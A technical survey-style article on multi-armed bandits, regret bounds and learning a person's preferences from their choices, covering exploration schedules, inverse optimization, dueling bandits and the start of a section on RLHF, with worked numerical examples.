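# Exploration and regret when a machine must infer preferences from a human's own choices

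## Bandits, regret and the inference of preferences from choices

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person chooses. Economists use it to predict how buyers would respond to a new tax. Computer scientists use it to build machines that recommend films or plan routes, because it is hard to write down in advance everything a user wants. The theory of multi-armed bandits, a separate field, concerns how quickly a machine can find the best of several options by trying them one at a time and seeing how well each trial turns out. Both subjects apply when a machine must find the best option for a human but sees only the human's choices and no score. Authors variously call the machine a robot, an assistant, a predictor or an observer, and the human a demonstrator, an expert or a learner.

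### The bandit and its regret

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic model, which has K options, or arms, and T rounds. In each round the machine pulls one arm and sees a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, unknown to the machine, and every pull is an independent draw from it. A pull gives no information about the other arms. The model goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and each round brings a new patient.

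The gap of an arm is the average reward of the best arm minus the average reward of that arm. Regret is the total reward lost, over all rounds so far, by not always choosing the best arm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write its expected value after n rounds as a sum over the arms:

regret(n) = Σ (gap of arm i) × (expected number of pulls of arm i in n rounds)

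The best arm has a gap of zero, so pulling it adds no regret. The gaps are fixed, so a machine can lower its regret only by pulling the poorer arms less often, but it has to pull an arm to find out that it is poor. Exploration means pulling an arm to learn about it, and exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best so far.

In a simple example, a machine chooses between two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The better arm gives 1 in 60% of pulls and the worse arm in 40%, so their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. If the machine picks at random for 10,000 rounds, it pulls the worse arm about 5,000 times and has a regret of about 1,000.

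### Exploration schedules

An exploration schedule is the rule that fixes how often and when a machine tries arms in order to learn about them. The simplest schedule is to try each arm once and never explore again. This greedy rule generally has a regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds because, as *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains, the best arm can do badly on its first pull and never be pulled again. In the example, the better arm pays 0 on its first pull with probability 0.4, and the worse arm pays 1 with probability 0.4, so both happen together with probability 0.16. The better arm's average then stays at 0, while the worse arm's average stays above 0 whatever that arm pays later, so the machine always chooses the worse arm and loses 0.2 per round. This kind of bad start alone brings the expected regret to about 320 after 10,000 rounds.

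Epsilon-greedy fixes this by pulling an arm at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise pulling the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose epsilon stays at 10%. Half of the random pulls land on the worse arm, and each of those adds 0.2 to regret, so exploration adds an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 per round, or 100 after 10,000 rounds. The machine may add more regret early on by exploiting the wrong arm. It soon identifies the better arm but keeps exploring at the same rate, so regret keeps growing.

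Researchers call a strategy consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed epsilon is not consistent. Letting epsilon shrink fixes this, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) named the condition "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. The machine must try every action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring, and in the limit it must always take the action that looks best. Exploring with probability 1/t in round t meets both requirements, because the probability goes to zero but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so exploration never ends. With probability 1/t², the sum stays below two and the machine explores only a handful of times, so it has the same problem as the greedy rule.

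The 1/t schedule explores very little, with about ten exploratory rounds in the first 10,000, about five of them on any one arm. Those rounds add only about 1 to regret, but they are too few to rely on. If the machine starts out favouring the worse arm, it has about five exploratory pulls of the better arm to correct itself, and five pulls of an arm that succeeds 60% of the time give two successes or fewer in about 32% of cases. The schedule is consistent, but consistency only guarantees behaviour in the limit, and regret can grow large before then. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a 2002 proof by Auer and colleagues that regret grows only logarithmically if epsilon is K/(d²t), where d is a positive number smaller than the smallest gap. In the example, this makes epsilon roughly 50/t, which gives about 314 exploratory rounds in 10,000 and adds about 31 to regret. However, someone has to supply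 d, and performance degrades quickly when d is not close to the true gap.

Singh and colleagues point out that reducing exploration over time also makes a machine slower to adapt, whereas a machine that explores persistently stays adaptable but never settles on the best behaviour. Reducing exploration is clearly the better choice while the arms stay the same.

All these schedules use the observed rewards only to choose which arm to exploit. Better methods keep a confidence interval for each arm, a range that very probably contains the arm's true average and narrows with each pull. In Slivkins's version, the range extends √(2 ln T / m) on either side of the observed average after m pulls.

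Successive elimination pulls all the arms in turn and drops an arm once the top of its interval lies below the bottom of another arm's interval. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) keeps every arm and in each round pulls the one whose interval has the highest top. That will be either an arm that has given high rewards or one that the machine has hardly tried, and both are reasonable to pull. Thompson sampling, from the 1933 paper, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown average, draws one value at random from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets pulled again.

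The constants in these methods are fairly large. With 10,000 rounds, successive elimination needs about 1,840 pulls of each arm before the two intervals separate (assuming the observed averages equal their true values), for a regret of about 370. The crude 10% rule loses only 100 to exploration over the same period. Over a million rounds, elimination does better, losing about 550 compared with about 10,000 for the 10% rule.

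### How low regret can go

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically for any strategy that does well on every set of arms. The last condition is needed because a strategy that always pulls the first arm has no regret at all when the first arm happens to be the best. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the theorem for yes/no arms. Take any strategy whose expected number of pulls of each poorer arm grows more slowly than every power of n, whatever the averages are. As n grows, its regret divided by ln n is eventually at least

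Σ (gap of arm i) / kl(average of arm i, average of the best arm), summed over the poorer arms,

where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how fast data from an arm with average p count against the hypothesis that its average is q. For the two arms of the example, kl(0.4, 0.6) is about 0.081, and 0.2 divided by 0.081 is about 2.47. The lower bound is therefore about 2.47 ln n, which comes to 23 at 10,000 rounds. Since the theorem concerns the limit, 23 is a guide to the size of the unavoidable loss and not a strict floor at that point.

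The proof uses a second bandit, identical except that the arm with average 0.4 now pays slightly more than 0.6 on average, and so is the best. A strategy that does well on every bandit must pull this arm nearly all the time in the second one. It must therefore pull the arm often enough in the first bandit to tell the two apart, which takes about ln n / 0.081 pulls in n rounds, or 114 in 10,000 rounds, while the 1/t schedule allots about five.

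The logarithmic bound applies when the arms are fixed and the number of rounds grows. Slivkins instead fixes the number of rounds, T, and looks for the hardest arms, proving that every algorithm has expected regret at least of order √(KT) on some set of K arms. In the proof, every arm is a fair coin except one, which comes up heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. Telling that coin from a fair one with 99% reliability takes more than 1/(4ε²) flips. If ε is of order √(K/T), the machine never collects enough flips to identify the biased coin reliably. In every round it has at least a one in twelve chance of choosing a wrong arm, which loses ε/2 in expected reward. Over T rounds, these losses add up to order √(KT).

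Intermediate gaps are thus the hardest, because a machine detects a large gap quickly, and a tiny gap adds little regret even if the machine never detects it. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the hard cases have gaps on the order of 0.01, far below the 0.2 of the example. The two bounds do not conflict, because the arms that are hardest over 10,000 rounds become easy over ten million.

Known methods come close to both limits. Successive elimination and UCB have a worst-case regret of order √(KT log T), and on any fixed set of arms their regret is at most of order log T times the sum of 1/gap over the suboptimal arms. Exploration schedules that ignore the observed rewards do worse. Slivkins's regret bound for epsilon-greedy, with epsilon shrinking roughly as t^(-1/3), grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

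### Inferring what a human wants

None of these methods can run without the rewards. Two fields have developed ways to infer rewards from behaviour, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists studying dynamic discrete choice and computer scientists studying inverse reinforcement learning both assume that a person acts to maximise some reward function, and they search for the one that best accounts for the person's actions. One economic study inferred Danish car buyers' preferences this way and used them to predict the effect of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of fitted route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. Both fields face the problem that many different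 reward functions can account for the same behaviour.

People do not always choose their best option, so inferring preferences from their choices requires a model of error. In the weaker of the two common models, the human is noisily optimal, meaning that they know which option is best and pick it more often than any other, with random slips. This model does not specify which slips are more likely than others. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition.

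The stronger model, Boltzmann-rational choice, assumes that the human chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β is a constant that expresses how reliably the human chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the human picks the best option more often. In the example, a human with β = 5 picks the better arm about 73% of the time, and one with β = 10 about 88%. For two options, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the gap in value, so an observer who knows β can calculate the gap from the choice frequencies. If the human is only assumed to be noisily optimal, the observer can learn which arm is best from the frequencies, but not the size of the gap.

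Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, but which option is best depends partly on circumstances the observer cannot see. Under a particular assumption about how those circumstances vary, the choices look random in exactly the Boltzmann pattern. The formula is the same whether the randomness represents mistakes or good reasons hidden from the observer, but the difference could matter a good deal to a machine deciding whether to overrule a choice.

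In the usual form of either model, the human already knows the value of each option, but real people often do not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who samples several film genres before finding out that thrillers are their favourite. A recommender that treats the early choices as settled taste will misinterpret them. The error can also last. If the human in the two-arm example follows the greedy rule, then with probability 0.16 they get stuck at the start and pull the worse arm in 9,999 of 10,000 rounds. A machine that assumes noisily optimal choice will then conclude, with great confidence, that the worse arm is better.

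Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning to the AI community, was already asking in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) quote the question in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* and give a reason for optimism. A learner reveals something about how bad an option is by when they give up on it, and someone who has finished learning no longer provides this information. They study the inverse bandit, their name for the task of estimating the arms' rewards by watching which arms someone pulls while learning. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, the machine also decides which arm to pull, after hearing the human's suggestion.

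Any answer to Russell's question depends on what the observer may assume about how the human learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learner follows one particular algorithm and that the observer knows its learning rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make weaker assumptions. In one of their models the human is merely no-regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the other, the human chooses by the Boltzmann formula from estimates that approach the true values over time. They stress that the formula alone does not describe learning. It describes a person who optimises imperfectly and, if β is fixed, keeps failing at the same rate. The formula can also serve as an exploration schedule, but β must then rise over time, as in the version that Singh and colleagues proved to be GLIE.

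### Four assumptions behind the standard results

The bandit results rest on four assumptions that a human in the loop can break.

In a standard bandit problem, the machine observes the reward of each arm it pulls and computes every average and confidence interval from these rewards. When the reward is a human's satisfaction, the machine observes only what the human does next.

In a stationary bandit, the reward distributions do not change, so old pulls are as informative as new ones. But a human who is still learning, or whose tastes shift, chooses differently in the tenth week than in the first, and pooling the two periods can give an estimate of their preferences that fits neither.

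In a bandit problem, the machine chooses which arms to pull, and without that control no schedule can guarantee that every arm is pulled often enough. When a human makes the choices, they may never try the option that would have suited them best, and the machine will not learn that option's value by watching more of the same choices.

In a bandit, the machine can recover from any mistake, because a pull has no effect on later rounds. For richer problems, Singh and colleagues assume that the machine can get from any situation to any other. A machine acting for one particular human cannot count on recovering, since a single bad trial may injure that person or destroy something they cannot replace.

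## When the human already chooses well, the machine hardly needs to explore

Learning from the choices of someone who already knows their preferences is easier for a machine than learning from rewards, because that person has already compared the options. In the best cases, the machine's total regret stays below a fixed number however long it runs. No strategy that does well on every ordinary bandit problem can achieve this.

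### Copying the most frequent choice

Chan and colleagues prove the simplest result of this kind. Suppose that the human is noisily optimal, so that they name the best arm most often, and that each choice is independent of the earlier ones. The machine counts how often the human has named each arm and pulls the one with the highest count. Write f* for the probability that the human names the best arm and fᵢ for the probability that they name arm i. However many rounds there are, the machine's expected regret is at most

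Σ (gap of arm i) / (√f* − √fᵢ)², summed over the poorer arms.

To see why, we can keep a tally that goes up by one when the human names the poorer arm i and down by one when they name the best arm. The machine can pull arm i in round t only if the tally is then at least zero. For any positive λ, exp(λ × tally) is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the tally is at least zero, so its average is at least the probability that the tally is at least zero. Because the rounds are independent, this average is the t-th power of its single-round value, 1 − f* − fᵢ + fᵢe^λ + f*e^(−λ). Setting e^λ = √(f*/fᵢ) minimizes the single-round value, giving 1 − (√f* − √fᵢ)². The probability of pulling arm i in round t is therefore at most exp(−t(√f* − √fᵢ)²). Over all rounds, these probabilities sum to at most 1/(√f* − √fᵢ)², and each pull of arm i adds the gap to the regret.

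In the running example, the two arms pay 60% and 40% of the time. If the human names the better one in 70% of rounds, (√0.7 − √0.3)² is about 0.083, and the machine's regret is at most 0.2/0.083, or about 2.4, for any number of rounds. The lower bound for an ordinary bandit with these arms is about 34 after a million rounds. The 2.4 bound is itself pessimistic, since an exact calculation for two arms gives about 3.4 expected wrong pulls if every tie goes the wrong way, for a regret of about 0.7. The human acting alone would do far worse than the machine, losing 0.06 per round to slips, or 60,000 over a million rounds.

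The regret is finite because the human names an arm regardless of which arm the machine pulls. This gives the machine evidence that an arm is poor without having to pull it. In an ordinary bandit, the machine gets that evidence only by pulling the arm, which adds 0.2 to the regret each time.

Evidence builds up faster when the human chooses the better arm more reliably. By the Kullback–Leibler measure, one pull of the worse arm supplies about 0.081 units of evidence that it is worse. One choice by the human who names the better arm 70% of the time supplies about 0.34, roughly four times as much. A human who names it only 51% of the time supplies 0.0008 per choice, a hundredth as much as a pull, and the regret bound rises to 1,000.

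Assuming that the human is right 70% of the time however close the arms are is also generous, because a Boltzmann-rational human makes more mistakes when the options are nearly equal. With β = 5, the bound is about 1.8 for a gap of 0.2 but about 32 for a gap of 0.01, and for small gaps it grows roughly as 8/(β² × gap). With the worst gap for a given number of rounds T, regret is again of order √T, as in an ordinary bandit, because choices between nearly equal options are nearly coin tosses. For any fixed set of arms, though, the regret stays finite.

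### A new menu in every round

If the human never made mistakes and the options never changed, the machine could copy the human's first choice and always be right. The problem is harder when the options change, because the machine must predict what the human would choose from a set it hasn't seen. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical resident who learns by watching an experienced physician. Each patient comes with a different set of treatments. The resident recommends one and then sees which one the physician chooses, but isn't told why, or how bad the recommendation was.

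Researchers call this problem online inverse linear optimization. Each item on a menu is a list of d numbers, its attributes. The human has a fixed list of d weights, w*, and values an item by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding the results. In each round, the machine recommends an item from that round's menu, and the human then chooses the item they value most. Regret is the total value of the human's choices minus the total value of the machine's recommendations. The standard scaling gives w* and every item a Euclidean length of at most 1, so each round adds at most 2 to the regret.

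Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, describes the problem as a variant of the contextual linear bandit, in which options have attributes that change from round to round. In this variant, the machine observes the best action instead of a reward. It has no reason to explore, because the human's choice depends on the menu and on w*, and is the same whatever the machine recommends. Recommending a treatment that looks poor would lose value and reveal nothing extra. The machine can therefore exploit in every round, and the only question is how quickly it stops making mistakes.

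### From growing regret to finite regret

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the online problem in 2017 and proved a regret of order √T with standard learning methods. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel lowered this to d⁴ ln T. In 2021 Gollapudi and colleagues reached d ln T with a geometric method. Roughly, the machine keeps the set of all weights that fit the choices so far and uses the set's centre of gravity as its estimate. Each wrong recommendation cuts away a fixed fraction of the set. Shrinking a d-dimensional set to a width of 1/T in every direction takes on the order of d ln T cuts, after which the remaining errors are too small to matter.

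A logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so, as Cai and colleagues note, the resident's regret keeps growing over a long enough career. Gollapudi and colleagues also had a bound that did not depend on T, but it was exponential in d ln d, which is astronomically large even for 25 attributes. No one knew whether a finite bound of reasonable size existed until August 2026, when Dewasurendra (2026) proved one of order d in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*. That method takes a weighted vote among about T^d tests, too many to run on any but small problems. In September, Cai and colleagues reached order d with a fast method.

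Later that month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the order to √d, the lowest possible. To see why, suppose that every weight is either +1/√d or −1/√d, with the signs chosen at random. In round i, the menu has two items that differ only in attribute i, where one has +1 and the other −1. Earlier rounds concerned other attributes, so the machine can only guess. It guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess adds 2/√d to the regret, so the total over d rounds is √d on average. With 25 attributes, the average regret is 5.

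Sakaue's method also needs an impractical amount of computation, and Sakaue asked whether a polynomial-time method could match it. In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) showed that one could. AI systems built on Google's Gemini models found the proofs for both of the fast methods from that autumn.

| Method | Order of regret | Order of computation per round |
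|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | √T | d |
| Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ ln T | polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | d ln T | polynomial in d and T |
| Sakaue, March 2026 | d ln T | d² |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | d | T to a power of order d |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | d | d² |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | √d | dT to a power of order d, or more |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | √d | d² log T on average, in the faster version |
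| Best possible | √d | |

Every method must also find the best item on the menu for a given set of weights. Most do this once per round, but Dewasurendra's method and Sakaue's September method may have to do it a huge number of times.

The constants differ as much as the orders. For 25 attributes, Cai and colleagues guarantee a total regret of at most about 520, and Gupta and colleagues at most about 64. Sakaue's guarantee is 2²¹√d, or about 10 million. Since no round can lose more than 2, this bound is no better than the trivial one until about five million rounds have passed, or about one million with a single attribute. It is lower than Cai and colleagues' bound only with more than ten billion attributes. Its importance was theoretical, since it settled the right order.

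Some sensible methods have a total regret that keeps growing, even when menus arrive at random from a fixed distribution instead of being picked by an opponent. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, study this setting for methods that choose some set of weights consistent with every choice so far. After 1,000 observed choices with 25 attributes, one such method has a 99% chance of having weights that rank the human's choice at the top, or tied for it, on at least 94% of new menus. But the error rate falls only as d/T, and adding up d/t over the rounds gives d ln T again. The paper constructs a case in which every method in this class has a regret of order d log(T/d). The method of Cai and colleagues avoids this growth because it doesn't have to fit every past choice.

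### How a fast method works

Cai and colleagues' method keeps an estimate p of the weights and a matrix H that records how much the machine has learned in each direction. At the start p is zero and H is the identity matrix. Each round has these steps:

1. The machine recommends the best item on the menu according to p. While p is zero, it uses any fixed non-zero weights.
2. If the human chooses the same item, nothing changes.
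3. Otherwise the machine subtracts the recommended item's attributes from those of the chosen item and scales the result to length 1. Call this direction v.
4. It computes s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v), which is 1 for a wholly new direction and smaller for a familiar one.
5. It adds (τ/s)vvᵀ to H and then moves p by αH⁻¹v, where τ = 1/(6d) and α = 1/(2√3 d). The steps are long in new directions and short in familiar ones.

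Suppose treatments have two attributes, efficacy and speed, and the physician gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The first menu has an effective but slow treatment, (1, 0), and a fast but weak one, (0, 1). The machine starts with the weights (1, 0) and recommends the effective treatment. The physician chooses the fast one, so the machine loses 0.2. The direction v is (−0.71, 0.71), and p becomes about (−0.09, 0.09).

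The second menu offers the effective treatment, (1, 0), or waiting, (0, 0). Since p now gives efficacy a negative weight, the machine recommends waiting and loses 0.6. After this correction, p is about (0.03, 0.10). Both weights are now positive, and speed counts for more than efficacy, as it should. The estimate is much shorter than w*, but only the ratio of the weights affects the recommendation. That ratio is still wrong, and the machine will correct it when the error changes a recommendation.

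The method works because every mistake points towards w*. By the human's weights, the chosen item is at least as good as the recommended one. By the machine's estimate, the recommended item is at least as good as the chosen one. Subtracting one inequality from the other shows that w* lies ahead of p in the direction v, by some distance r. The value lost in the round is at most 2r, so a large loss means that the estimate has a lot of room to improve in that direction.

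Cai and colleagues turn this into a bound by tracking D, the distance from p to w* as measured by H. They show that each mistake changes D² by at most −αr + α²s². The first term is progress, and the second is the progress lost by taking a step of fixed size without knowing r. D² starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below zero, so the sum of all the r's is at most 1/α plus α times the sum of all the s²'s.

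The update to H divides by s so that the s²'s have a finite sum. With a single attribute, s² then shrinks roughly as 1/t². Without the division, it shrinks as 1/t and the sum grows like ln T. An infinite sum was useful for exploration schedules, but here the sum must be finite to keep regret finite. With d attributes, the s²'s add up to at most 24d², so the r's add up to at most 6√3 d, and regret is at most twice that, about 20.8d.

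Gupta and colleagues remove the excess factor of √d by letting the machine undo its updates to H. In the method of Cai and colleagues, H only grows, and each addition increases the measured distance to w*, so both the additions and the steps have to be small. Gupta and colleagues use larger additions and longer steps, but the machine cancels an addition once the estimate has moved far enough from where it made the addition. Without cancelling, the larger additions would bring the estimate to a halt. For example, if every correction pointed the same way, the steps would total at most 3/√d, which is too short to reach a w* of length 1 when there are ten or more attributes.

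Sakaue's September method scores every pair of items on the menu instead of estimating w*. Each score measures how much better one item looks than the other, based on past choices, and is calculated at several levels of precision. The scores can be circular, as in rock, paper, scissors, so there may be no clear winner. The machine therefore picks at random, with probabilities chosen so that no item looks better on average than the random pick. Such probabilities always exist, by the same theorem that guarantees a safe mixed strategy in that game. After the human chooses, the machine adjusts the scores in favour of that choice. At each level of precision, the machine starts with a fixed stock of uncertainty, and each loss uses up some of it. Weighted by precision, the stocks add up to order √d.

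Another result from Cai and colleagues bears on whether rewards would help. If the machine learned the exact value of r after each mistake, in addition to the direction v, the best achievable total for the r's would be exactly √d. Gupta and colleagues, whose machine sees only choices, keep the same total below 6.4√d. Knowing the size of every mistake could therefore improve their worst-case guarantee by a factor of at most about six, whatever the number of attributes or rounds.

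### Counting surprises

In all these results the human makes a choice in every round, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants a machine to take over the work. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a human who steps in only when something goes wrong. The machine faces a series of tasks, such as parking or driving to work. Each task has a known reward, such as one for ending up in the parking space. The human adds an unknown reward that is the same in every task and covers things like courtesy to pedestrians. The machine proposes a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the human is surprised and demonstrates the best policy. The aim is to have few surprises.

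Their algorithm draws an ellipsoid around all the rewards the human might have and proposes the policy that is best for the reward at its centre. A surprise rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the machine draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. Each surprise shrinks the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))), where d is the number of unknown components of the reward. A small region around the true reward always stays inside the ellipsoid, so there can be at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) surprises, which is of order d² log(d/ε). With ten components and a tolerance ε of 0.01, this comes to about 1,570.

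Some surprises are unavoidable if the machine can't choose the tasks. In the worst case, the right choice in each task depends on whether one component of the reward is above or below the midpoint of its remaining possible range. The machine is wrong about half the time, and each task halves the range. Amin and colleagues use this construction to show that every algorithm can face at least on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises.

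If the machine can instead design the tasks, it can use one that Amin and colleagues describe, in which every situation offers a choice between staying there forever and moving to a reference situation with a reward of zero. The human's demonstration then shows, for every situation at once, whether its hidden reward is above or below a threshold the machine has set. Each demonstration halves the range in which each reward could lie, so the machine needs only seven to find every hidden reward to within 0.01, however many situations there are.

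Seven demonstrations are far fewer than the 1,570 surprises in the guarantee, and they also let the machine identify the reward function, up to a constant that has no effect on behaviour. When the tasks come from outside, the machine may never identify it. If the same task comes up every day, for example, the machine learns nothing after the first demonstration, but it also faces no more surprises, because it can repeat what the human did.

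The regret results above also limit the number of surprises, because each surprise adds more than ε to a finite total regret. This limit grows as 1/ε, while the limit of Amin and colleagues grows only as log(1/ε), so theirs is the better guarantee for a human with exacting standards (a small ε).

### When the human chooses badly

Cai and colleagues' proof needs only that the human's choice is at least as good as the machine's recommendation. Most of the results for menus and tasks assume more, that people choose what is best for them, which they do not always do. Under the weaker assumption, a resident can learn from a mediocre physician as long as the resident is no better. Regret then measures how far the machine's recommendation falls short of the human's actual choice.

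The problem is harder when the human sometimes chooses something worse than the recommendation. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, allow up to C rounds in which the human's choice is not the best one. Their results cover a special family of menus called M-convex, such as choosing the best five items out of 25. Suppose first that the human makes no mistakes. If they take item i and leave item j when they could have swapped them, then i must be worth more to them than j. The machine records this as an arrow from i to j and bases its recommendation on the centre of gravity of all the weights that agree with the arrows. Each mistake by the machine removes at least 37% of the remaining volume of weights. Every possible ranking of the 25 items takes up an equal share of the original volume, and at least one such share always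 remains, so the machine can make at most 126 mistakes.

A bad choice by the human adds a false arrow. The machine may still recommend correctly for a long time, but a true arrow may eventually contradict the false one. The arrows then form a loop, in which i is worth more than j and j more than i. The machine can't determine which arrow is false, so it erases them all and starts again. It restarts at most C times, and its regret is of order (C + 1)d log d. This is safe but wasteful, because one bad choice can add as much regret as learning everything from scratch.

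In later methods, the regret added by a bad choice depends on how bad the choice was. Let C now stand for the total value by which the human's choices fall below the machine's recommendations. Cai and colleagues prove a regret of order d + C, but only if the machine knows an upper limit on C in advance. Their steps shrink so fast that the estimate can move only a limited total distance, so enough bad choices can push it too far off for later perfect choices to correct. The method of Gupta and colleagues can recover because it cancels old updates, and it achieves order √d + C without advance knowledge of C. Dewasurendra's slower method has a similar guarantee, of order d plus the human's total shortfall.

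No method can avoid regret of order C in the worst case. For the first hundred rounds, a human might choose as if they had entirely different weights. The machine cannot distinguish this human from one who really has those weights, so whatever it does will be wrong for one of them.

*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, November 2026) separates the machine's regret relative to the human's choices from its regret relative to the best possible choices, two quantities that these bounds combine. Let d be the number of attributes and D the total value that the human loses through their own bad choices. The machine's regret relative to the human's choices is at most of order √d + d^(1/4)√D, and its regret relative to the best choices is at most D more than that. With 25 attributes and D = 10,000, and leaving out constant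 factors, the machine falls at most about 230 short of the human but may fall about 10,230 short of the best, with 10,000 of that shortfall due to the human's own errors.

This is an upper limit, and a machine may do much better. It can even beat the human, which makes its regret against the human negative. Over a million rounds, the 70% human loses 60,000, so D is 60,000, but the machine that copies their most frequent choice loses at most 2.4. The human's slips cancel out because they are independent and the better arm is always the more likely choice.

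Sakaue's November paper has a similar result for a related problem in which the options change. In each round the machine estimates an item's value and is told only whether the estimate was too high or too low, and the answer is sometimes wrong. If each answer is right with probability (1 + κ)/2, independently of the others, the total error is of order √d/κ², however long the machine runs. Compared with perfect answers, this multiplies the total by about six when answers are right 70% of the time (κ = 0.4), and by 2,500 when they are right 51% of the time (κ = 0.02).

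How well the machine can do therefore depends less on how often the human errs than on whether the errors are independent. The machine incurs almost no regret if the human errs at random in 30% of rounds, but if the human consistently prefers the wrong option, its regret grows in every round by the full gap in reward between that option and the best one. People who are still learning what they like can get stuck preferring the wrong option.

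## When the machine decides what to ask, exploration is needed again

In the menu problems, the human chose from everything on offer, so the machine saw their favourite no matter what it recommended. Many machines cannot get that kind of feedback. A language model can answer a question in countless ways, but a person can compare only the few it shows them. If the model never shows its best answer, it cannot learn how good that answer is from comparisons among the others. So the machine again has to try options that may turn out to be poor.

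### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the machine shows two arms in each round and the human says which one they prefer. The machine never sees a reward. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) defines the regret of a round as the average of the two arms' gaps from the best arm. The only way to add no regret is to show the best arm twice, but a choice between two copies of the same arm gives no information. Comparing the best arm with another one always adds half of that arm's gap to the regret.

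Most theory about comparisons assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the constant β absorbed into the units of reward. When the rewards differ by 1 in these units, the human picks the better option 73% of the time. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only differences. As before, the human already knows how good each option is and makes random mistakes. The model also rules out circular preferences, because if the human usually picks A over B and B over C, they pick A over C even more often.

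In the running example, a human with β = 5 prefers the better arm 73% of the time. Each comparison provides kl(0.27, 0.5), or about 0.11 units of evidence, so by Lai and Robbins's reasoning the machine needs about 83 comparisons over 10,000 rounds. Each comparison adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 8, and the total grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. When the same human named an arm in every round regardless of what the machine pulled, regret stayed below 1.8 however many rounds were played. A less reliable human with β = 1 prefers the better arm only 55% of the time, so the machine needs many more comparisons, and its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 185.

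The first results needed weaker assumptions than Bradley–Terry. Yue and Joachims studied the problem in 2009 for search engines, where users' clicks can show which of two rankings of results they prefer. Their method for a continuous range of options had regret of order T^(3/4). In 2012 Yue, Broder, Kleinberg and Joachims reached order (K/ε) ln T for K arms, where ε is the amount by which the best arm's win rate against the runner-up exceeds 50%. They measured regret in win rates instead of rewards, and assumed that the human ranks the arms consistently and that an arm's win rate rises with its distance above its opponent in that ranking, but not too abruptly. No method can improve on this order for the hardest sets of arms.

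### Language-model answers as arms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, is a dueling bandit in which the arms are answers. A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Training starts from a reference model, which has usually learned to imitate good answers written by people. Human annotators compare pairs of answers, the machine fits rewards to their choices, and training shifts the model towards answers with higher rewards. To keep the model from drifting too far, the machine maximises

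average reward − λ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/λ). A small λ lets the model move far from the reference. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best value for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was around 0.01 or 0.02.

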